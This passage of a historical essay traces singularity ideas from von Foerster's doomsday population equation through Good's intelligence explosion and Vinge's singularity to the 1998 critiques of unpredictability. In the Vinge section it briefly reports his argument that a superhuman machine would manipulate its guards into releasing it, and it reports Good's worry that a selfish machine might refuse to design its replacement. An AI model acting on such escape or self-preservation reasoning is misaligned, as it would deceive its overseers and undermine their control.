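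Its main argument was serious, though. Optimists of the time believed that technology would keep feeding a growing population, and pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his students sided with the optimists on food. Population growth had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions, so they expected technology to keep up for at least three more generations. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". By their formula, about 60 trillion people would still have some two square metres of land each one day before the end, and would stand shoulder to shoulder only in the last three hours.

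To show that the date was reliable, the authors calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The authors argued that by 1960 the prediction required extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is roughly right in years but badly misleading in doublings, because the population on their curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 and infinitely often between 1958 and 2026.

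### The demographers' objections

The equation became famous at once. The cartoonist Walt Kelly put it into his comic strip *Pogo*, and *Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961. Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "absurd", according to Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026). The demographer Ansley Coale was among the letter writers. The authors answered both batches and were still defending their work in April 1962, in a letter on "projections" and "forecasts" that Umpleby lists with the rest of the exchange in *Papers on World Population*.

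According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), one complaint was that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. In 1960 the world had about 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that birth rate, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year if nobody had died, but the equation requires faster growth from 1998 onwards. By the end of 2022 it requires 25% a year, roughly what would happen if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year and nobody died.

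The two sides also disagreed about what drives growth. Demographers work from fertility and mortality, usually adding expected births and subtracting expected deaths region by region. Von Foerster's group insisted on a further factor, people's ability to communicate and so enlarge the resources available to them. The group could point to two thousand years of data, and the rival curves had a poor record. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, recount that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted S-curves to world population and predicted a series of ceilings, each of which the population passed.

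It was harder to settle whether von Foerster and his students had made a forecast at all. In demography, a projection is what would follow from certain assumptions, and a forecast is what the demographer expects to happen. They made a projection in the subtitle of their 1960 paper, where they wrote that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. In the text, however, they wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". They also proposed preventing it with a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. So they clearly thought population growth could change course, even if their equation didn't allow for it.

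### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The formula can be set beside United Nations estimates of the actual population, both in billions and for the start of the year:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the actual population was ahead of the doomsday curve. *Science* published the letters "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Gândul's *Oamenii de știință au prezis în 1960 că lumea se va sfârși* (2026) found that textbooks of genetics, ecology and demography regularly cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually as a serious claim. A chemical industry witness used the equation to argue for pesticides before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and it also came up in a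 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court.

The world's population fell behind the formula at about the halfway point. *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) gave the population as about 5.6 billion in the summer of 1994, when the formula gives 5.7 billion. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) still has the population ahead of the formula in that year, but a difference of 1 or 2% is within the error of any such comparison. The disagreement soon stopped mattering, because by September 2005 the formula had reached 8.7 billion, while *Population Equation* (Dahl, 2005) put the population at about 6.5 billion.

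But the rule behind the formula had failed much earlier. It requires the percentage growth rate to rise for ever, and the actual rate peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication. Population counts still seemed to support the forecast for decades. The actual rate at its peak was about 2% a year, well above the 1.5% that the formula gives for 1960, so the population kept gaining on the curve until the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By then it was about a tenth above the curve. That lead then shrank, but it lasted longer because the population was young and included many future parents.

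Lehman and colleagues plotted growth per head against the size of the population, which makes the change much easier to see. They used the rule

growth per head = r + sN,

where r and s are constants. If s is positive, more people means faster growth per head, and the curve has a finite-time singularity. If s is negative, the curve is an S-curve. On their data s was positive for about 12,000 years, with interruptions such as the plague of the fourteenth century, and turned negative quite suddenly in the mid-1960s.

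According to the Hungarian news site Origo (2026), the population had surged because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and parents who expected their children to survive then had fewer. Lehman and colleagues add new methods of birth control, the entry of women into all parts of the workforce, and the growing importance of education, which led people to have children later.

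They criticise the 1960 model because it has no way for population growth to stop accelerating, as it eventually must on a finite planet. They also interpret the singularity more usefully than von Foerster did, as the latest date by which something in nature or society must have stopped the growth. The formula must therefore fail by then, but it can't be used to predict what will stop the growth or how unpleasant that will be.

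### What a good fit can prove

There are several competing explanations for why the curve fit the data for so long. Von Foerster attributed it to cooperation. Lehman and colleagues trace the acceleration to farming, in which people and their crops and animals help each other multiply. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen got a similar curve by letting the number of people the Earth can support rise faster than the population. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, assume that growth depends on the number of possible pairs among N people, N(N − 1)/2. For large N this is nearly proportional to N², which gives a hyperbola. This is an odd account of reproduction, because doubling the number of potential partners does not double the number of children a couple has.

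All four mechanisms can produce the same rising curve, so we cannot tell from the curve which one was at work. They differ in when they would stop, which a forecaster in 1960 needed to know.

The 24 points may also have made the past look smoother than it was. *Global population* (2024), a study of data up to 2023, found that the pattern of growth changed at the start of the Neolithic and again around the fall of the Roman Empire. A 7% scatter around a curve spanning two thousand years is easily compatible with such changes.

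Bellina and colleagues also point out that von Foerster's equation treats population as a quantity that changes smoothly at every instant, although people come in whole numbers. If the equation instead moves forward in steps, the population is finite at every date. A simple hyperbola with von Foerster's constants, advanced a year at a time from 1960, reaches about 50 billion by 2026. That is still six times the actual population, so a forecaster who used the stepwise version would also have been wrong, and for the same reason.

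### Friday, 13 November 2026

When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, as Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) reported that morning. The United Nations expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, and people in dozens of countries now worried about too few births.

Most of the coverage treated the equation as a curiosity, but some of it was fair to von Foerster. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), which summarised an article in *Ars Technica*, cited the historian Alan MacEachern, who said that the equation had been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Head Topics also credited the authors with predicting the solution, because the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as they had recommended.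 They were about right on the size of the necessary fall, but they had expected controlling the birth rate to be extraordinarily difficult, and had mentioned taxes on large families among the proposals for doing it. Most of the fall came instead from decisions that parents made for their own reasons.

UA.News also described the prediction as one of exponential growth, but the infinity came entirely from the mistaken assumption that the growth rate itself would keep rising. If the population had grown exponentially from 1960, starting at the formula's level of 2.8 billion and at its rate for that year, about 1.5%, it would have reached 7.5 billion in November 2026, not far below the true figure.

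### Good's intelligence explosion

In von Foerster's account, growth sped itself up because more people could cooperate better. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the war, considered a different kind of feedback, in which machines would design machines. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He said machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

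Three years later, he described the route in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good (1962) thought the hardest part might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine. "Explosive" development in science would follow, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a rate well short of infinite. He guessed the date would be 1978.

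Good also considered what might prevent an intelligence explosion. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead. A very large brain, natural or artificial, might be impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries are. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case the machines would merely be "fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating languages and writing uninspired music, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

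The version that later writers quote is from Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good had first drafted in April 1963. Most of it concerns the brain, memory and meaning, because he expected the first such machine to rely on vast artificial neural networks. The argument for the explosion takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
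2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is sound if people built the first one and it was the best they could do. A designer that far surpasses them should then be able to improve on their best work, including itself. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to justify. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second 150, the third 175 and the fourth 187.5, so that each gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none ever reaches 200. An explosion also requires the gains to stay large and the time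 between generations to stay short. In terms of a growth equation, Good gave a reason for ability to feed back into its own growth, but he did not show how strong that feedback would be.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. This conclusion does not depend on infinite progress, because machines that far surpass people at every intellectual task, including invention, could do the inventing even if progress levelled off soon afterwards. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

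I. J. Good never used the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, and he did not treat what came afterwards as unknowable. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

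## Vinge and the image of the black hole, 1982 to 1993

Unlike Good, Vernor Vinge thought the world after such machines would be unknowable, and he called the change a singularity. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote fiction. In the interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used the word this way in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He said it occurred to him there that things would be very different very soon after anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

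Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer understand what was happening. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists the piece as the earliest example of the word "singularity" in this sense.

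Vinge's comparison concerns what people can know. He named no quantity that would grow to infinity, and he drew no curve. He placed the obstacle to knowledge at the centre of the black hole, where general relativity breaks down, although the event horizon is what hides the centre from outside observers.

### A problem for writers

In the rest of the passage, Vinge wrote that he believed the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

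Hard science fiction tries to work out what technology could really do, and Vinge thought that superhuman minds would arrive long before anyone built an interstellar empire. A writer who extrapolates as far as the empire therefore has to include those minds, which means inventing the thoughts and aims of characters far cleverer than any author. A story can avoid this problem with a war that sets technology back while people are still in charge.

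As a young man, Vinge had come up against the problem that an author may be unable to portray a person far more intelligent than the author. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his first story was about a man with computer-enhanced intelligence, but his younger sister persuaded him to put it aside and write about a chimpanzee instead. That became "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), in which scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a vast database and raise the animal to human intelligence, which an author can still portray. When Vinge later tried to sell the story about the man, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

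Campbell was objecting to a single character. To conclude that a whole century would be unforeseeable, Vinge also had to assume that superhuman minds would run the world, because a lone genius with no influence would leave everyone else's future largely unchanged.

### Missing the singularity

*The Peace War* (1984) is set after a catastrophe, which Vinge had described in *Omni* as a way to keep a story's future intelligible. In its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), progress continues but the characters miss the result. They have devices that create a "bobble", a sealed region in which time stops and nothing outside can harm the contents. A few people have used bobbles to travel into the future, and when they come out, some time after 2250, Earth's cities are empty and in ruins.

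The survivors can reconstruct only what led up to the disappearance. In the early twenty-third century, some slightly superhuman people learned to distil antimatter from the Sun and build a time machine. Two years later, another, slightly more intelligent group found such projects boring. In *The Singularity*, Stewart Brand (1999) recounts that innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then days, and that the record then stops. The characters call the event the Singularity. Extrapolation fails at that point, and understanding what followed would require "new models" too difficult for a human mind.

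Two astronauts among the survivors suspect that humanity became too intelligent to have any further use for the Earth. Vinge seems to favour their theory but never confirms it. He leaves the singularity itself as a gap in the evidence, and much of the book is a murder mystery among the people left behind. Either a blow-up or double exponential growth could produce the shortening intervals in the record, and the plot works with both.

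In an afterword, Vinge predicted that the singularity would really happen within his readers' lifetime. An essayist for Reactor (2008) remembered being astonished by this in 1987. The essayist had thought the singularity was a terrific idea for a story but "too obviously silly for anyone to really believe".

Vinge found another way round the problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of physics limit intelligence differently in different parts of the galaxy. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes four zones, starting with the galaxy's core, where no intelligence can exist. Earth lies in the next zone out, which allows only limited artificial intelligence and no faster-than-light travel. Farther out, machines can be superhuman, and at the outer edge minds become almost godlike. Changing the physics let Vinge put starships and human-sized characters in the same story. He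 told Blaschke that the zones gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress".

### How the word spread

The term first spread through science fiction, and its meaning soon shifted. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in the magazine *Analog* in April 1989, a character credits the idea to Vinge and defines the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. This definition omits superhuman intelligence, the cause in Vinge's account. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, describes how the heroine meets headbands, microscopic robots and rejuvenation one at a time, worries about each, and then tries it. She encounters nothing like an impenetrable barrier, since she can take every step for reasons she understands.

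By 1994 the word was familiar enough for the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* to joke about an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly about the singularity and call microelectronics a "doomed" industry. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character promises that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire. A character in MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick wrote a nonfiction book on the subject, *The Spike* (1997), in which he expected the upheaval around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2030. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept, and 13 sent comments.

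Technologists had taken up the word too. Brand named the computer designer Danny Hillis among those who used it as shorthand for accelerating and converging technologies. Some enthusiasts had agreed on a date of about 2035 for what they called the "techno-rapture", but they disagreed about what would cause it. Some expected the cause to be machines that could build copies of themselves atom by atom, while others expected computing, biology and nanotechnology to speed one another up.

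Brand also developed the black hole metaphor further than Vinge had. He compared the future beyond the singularity to the region behind an event horizon, and the strain of living through rapid change to the way a black hole stretches a falling traveller "like taffy". He thought a society might be stretched in the same way, with some people using each new technology to move far ahead while others lagged behind.

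### The argument of 1993

Vinge made his full case in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens with the forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. Vinge saw four ways in which it might happen:

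- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge was more confident that one of the routes would succeed because there were several. But he acknowledged that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would set back all three.

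Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He believed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing software that would make a group more effective than its individual members. He had hoped that this approach would also be clearly safer, but he came to doubt it. Enhanced individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and they would still have the aggression that humans had evolved over millions of years.

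Vinge next argued that progress would speed up. Animals adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results. People can imagine what would happen and reject bad ideas without trying them, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that could do this much faster than people would gain a comparable advantage over them. Part of their progress would be creating still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale".

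The comparison with evolution supports one large jump in speed well, but it gives weaker support for a chain of jumps, because people used their imagination to invent farming and steam engines, not to redesign their own brains. For the chain, Vinge relied, as Good did, on the idea that an intelligent enough designer can design a better designer. He didn't estimate how much shorter each interval would be. He called the process an "exponential runaway", but literal exponential growth doesn't become infinite at any date.

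Vinge argued that the old models would then fail because people would no longer drive events. He distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in kind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would have a year's thought in about 32 seconds. To illustrate the limits of speed alone, Vinge asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

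Vinge's claim about models depends mostly on strongly superhuman minds. A fast human mind would do in an afternoon what people might have done in centuries, but a forecaster who knew something about people could still say something about the outcome. Vinge said he had only analogies for a strongly superhuman mind, and the closest was the rise of humankind among the animals. He guessed that such minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy or merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would no longer apply.

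Vinge also thought that nobody could prevent the event if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages, he believed, that a ban would merely ensure that someone else made the advance first. He argued that locking up a superhuman machine would also fail, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that incidentally set the prisoner free. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

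### Smarter than human, or only faster than before

Von Neumann's conversation with Ulam was already about technology accelerating towards a singularity. Vinge quoted it in 1993, and in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* he explained how his own idea differed. He agreed with von Neumann that the situation would become unknowable, but said the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". He had written in 1993 that without superhuman intelligence, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

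Vinge illustrated the difference in 1997 with an example that Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge imagined a time machine bringing Mark Twain to the present. Someone could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and Vinge thought he would love it. The same explanation would leave a goldfish "permanently clueless". Ordinary progress, however fast, puts people in Twain's position, because they fall behind but could catch up if progress paused. Vinge's singularity would put them in the goldfish's position, where more time would not help. Stiegler's character, who defined the singularity by the pace of change, was closer to von Neumann than to Vinge.

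Vinge took the idea of a limit to knowledge from physics, but not the idea of infinite quantities. In a passage that More also quotes, he denied meaning that "some variable blows up to infinity". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he again explained the name by a limit to knowledge, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 2005 talk, Vinge said he took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, as at the corner of the absolute value function.

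"Less knowable" is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", and only the stronger one resembles the impenetrable centre of a black hole.

Vinge's 1993 paper does not use the image of the black hole. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he took his other image from fluid dynamics. When a blunt object moves through air faster than sound, a shock wave stands a little way ahead of it, and the gap narrows as the object speeds up. Vinge said that the singularity, too, "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". He had noticed that radical ideas, which took decades to become commonplace when he started writing in the 1960s, now took more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

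### The window from 2005 to 2030

The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had charted it. He estimated the date from when computers would match the computing power of the human brain, but experts disagreed widely about how much power that was. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single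 neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand would take 15 years, and closing a gap of ten billion would take about 50, until 2042.

Vinge's window is close to Moravec's range but ends slightly earlier. This is odd, because Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His belief that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building such machines may explain the difference. He thought that if the most pessimistic estimate was right, there might never be a singularity, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate hardware design. Processor clock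 speeds did level off soon after, but total computing power kept rising as manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

In an interview from the late 1990s, Vinge said that his estimated dates for the singularity had not changed and that it was not certain to happen. More's quotation of the interview gives 2004 as the first year of the range. In 2003 Vinge told Blaschke that he had changed how much weight he gave to the various routes, but not the basic idea. He died on 20 March 2024, at the age of 79.

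Vinge's central forecast in 1993 was that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. His outer limit, the end of 2030, is still four years away as of December 2026. AI systems already outperform specialists at some kinds of intellectual work, but Vinge told Blaschke that the new beings would be "smarter than humans in every way we think of humans being smart and creative". By that standard, superhuman intelligence has not yet arrived.

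People may still disagree in 2030, when Vinge's window ends, about whether he was right, because he thought the transition could take two forms. In a "hard takeoff" it might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, and everyone would know afterwards that it had happened. In a "soft takeoff" it would take years, and even the beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". He hoped for the soft kind, which would give people time to think about what was happening and influence it.

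### If no singularity comes

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen, and in February 2007 he gave a talk on it for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he said that he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Events after it would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term planning impractical almost by definition. If it never came, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful.

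He thought the most plausible reason for failure was that programmers would never learn to make full use of the hardware. Two years earlier he had suggested a possible law in which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If making the hardware a thousand times more powerful improved the software by a certain amount, improving it by the same amount again would take another thousandfold increase. Exponential progress in hardware would therefore produce only linear progress in software.

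In the period Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ambitious software projects fail more and more spectacularly. He noted that human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once. Buyers lose interest in faster machines that nobody can exploit, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stops improving even though no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge imagined that by 2040 ageing computer enthusiasts would be wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity was.

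He sketched three futures for a world like that. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which he considered a very plausible way for civilisation to end, especially under environmental stress. In another, a golden age, population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In the last, civilisation repeatedly falls to disasters and recovers, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He said people know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst of them could kill everyone on Earth.

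Vinge's main recommendation was therefore to build self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth. Launching a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, about the same as in 1980. He urged people to reject any major programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut this cost at least tenfold.

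## The dispute over an unknowable future, from 1998

In 1998 a group of critics who knew Vinge's idea well mostly accepted that superhuman machines were possible, but they objected to his claim that people could know nothing about the world afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen of them wrote comments, and Vinge replied to every one. I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits.

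Vinge remarked that he was used to a different objection, since most people he had talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

A future can be "unknowable" because people cannot predict it, imagine it, or understand it. A message of July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. It took Vinge to be worried about something worse, an inability to imagine the possibilities. The goldfish in Vinge's comparison is even more limited, because it would not understand the modern world even if someone explained it. Someone who fails to predict an election can still imagine either result and understand the one that happens, so people's failure to predict the future does not by itself show that they could not understand it.

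### Bostrom's three meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three ideas under the one word, in a comment that Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, later reprinted:

- **Verticality:** a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

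Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and technology advanced rapidly, but people could still predict a good deal, some would say that no singularity had happened, and others that it had happened but Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but he wanted it settled so that people would not talk past one another.

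He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Unpredictability means that nobody can know what the world will be like after the singularity, a much stronger claim than that nobody knows yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because they could not tell which present actions would help. This consequence doesn't refute the claim, but it is awkward for Vinge, who hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be safer, and so assumed that he knew something about the outcome.

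LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* points out that the chess argument for a prediction horizon still allows some predictions. A weak player cannot predict a strong program's next move, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win.

Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic rationality to make some of their behaviour predictable. He also thought that people might predict much more by asking what the new minds would want. People would create those minds, or become them, and should therefore be able to influence their values. A superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, so the future might have only a few possible "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people were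 likely to hold at the time.

These predictions are not equally strong. Predicting expansion through space requires little more than physics and one agent that wants more resources, so it nearly falls under the exception in Bostrom's own definition. We can infer something from economic rationality about how agents pursue their aims, but very little about what those aims are. We could predict the most from the tracks, but only if the builders gave the machine the values they intended, and Bostrom thought that only a serious mistake would prevent this. He admitted that even if we knew the values, it might be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would satisfy them best, or to imagine what life in such a world would feel like. Superhuman minds could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, and we might still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

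### Goldfish, insects and general reasoners

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison because it ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand a mind much higher up. He thought the important difference was between minds that can reason abstractly and minds that cannot. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have a general language that can express a vast range of ideas. Theories of logic and computation draw a similarly sharp line between general systems and narrow ones. Hanson added that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if somebody explained it in enough detail.

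The theory of computation supports Hanson up to a point. A general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. But a person working with pencil and paper at one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second's work by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second. A person could also follow every step without understanding the calculation as a whole. Hanson's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that any thought is beyond people in principle, but it is less informative about how much they could understand in a lifetime.

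His partial answer was that humanity does not share the limits of one person. Groups already understand things that no single member understands, and manage systems too complex for any one of them. He also noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He saw "no sharp horizon" ahead, only a view that faded "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He asked Vinge to disavow the "opaque wall", because many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to think about what lay behind it.

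Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, questioned whether even insects are as ignorant of people as the comparison suggests. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote in one of the messages collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around people. People might likewise be able to predict the simpler behaviour of superhuman minds. But natural selection took millions of years and countless insect deaths to produce those instincts, and they did not prepare the survivors for insecticides. People could similarly predict something about superhuman minds and still miss what they most needed to know.

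### What the word suggests

Several commentators disliked the word "singularity". Peter McCluskey complained that its mathematical overtones encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a "square wave", a sudden jump from one level to another, when an S-curve was more realistic. He hoped it was not too late to rename the concept "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Max More thought the idea combined excitement about technology with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes".

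The new name might have made things worse. Broderick reported in his comment that Anders Sandberg had already found three versions of the singularity in circulation. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is where the S-curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is a date after which events become too strange to predict or understand. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because people tend to see it as destiny. He thought it ends discussion much as "It is the Will of God" does among believers. Broderick added that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because nobody can see past it. A future can be hard to predict without involving new universes or rewritten laws of physics.

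The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford took the mathematics more literally. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there always is one. The hyperbolic rule dx/dt = 0.02x², which goes to infinity in year 50, shows what he meant. Suppose that resistance grows faster than x does, so that the rule becomes

dx/dt = 0.02x² − 0.00002x³.

Now x can never pass 1,000, but it still climbs from 50 to 500 in a little over a year, reaching 500 about three months after the original curve becomes infinite. This kind of resistance removes the infinity but leaves most of the upheaval, which was what worried Vinge.

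Benford meant practical resistance. Equipment would break down, power would fail, and a small group that advanced beyond everyone else's view would still need protection from the envy of an "outraged humanity". Vinge, however, thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon build their own infrastructure and have no special need of the people they left behind.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge agreed with McCluskey about the word, and thought its suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence", apart from its religious associations. He had wanted the idea of a wall from general relativity, and traced it back to mathematical modelling, where a singularity is "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a milder image than the centre of a black hole, because a description is still possible.

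He now reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He found this mild version "very credible". He still intuitively favoured the strong version, in which superhuman minds are unknowable, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and had found views like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

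Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman mind might differ from it mainly in its unconscious parts. Its conscious part, which makes the decisions, might be no deeper than a person's, while a far larger unconscious part gathered and compared information. Such a creature would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought people could imagine this fairly well, since they already depend on mental processes they cannot observe.

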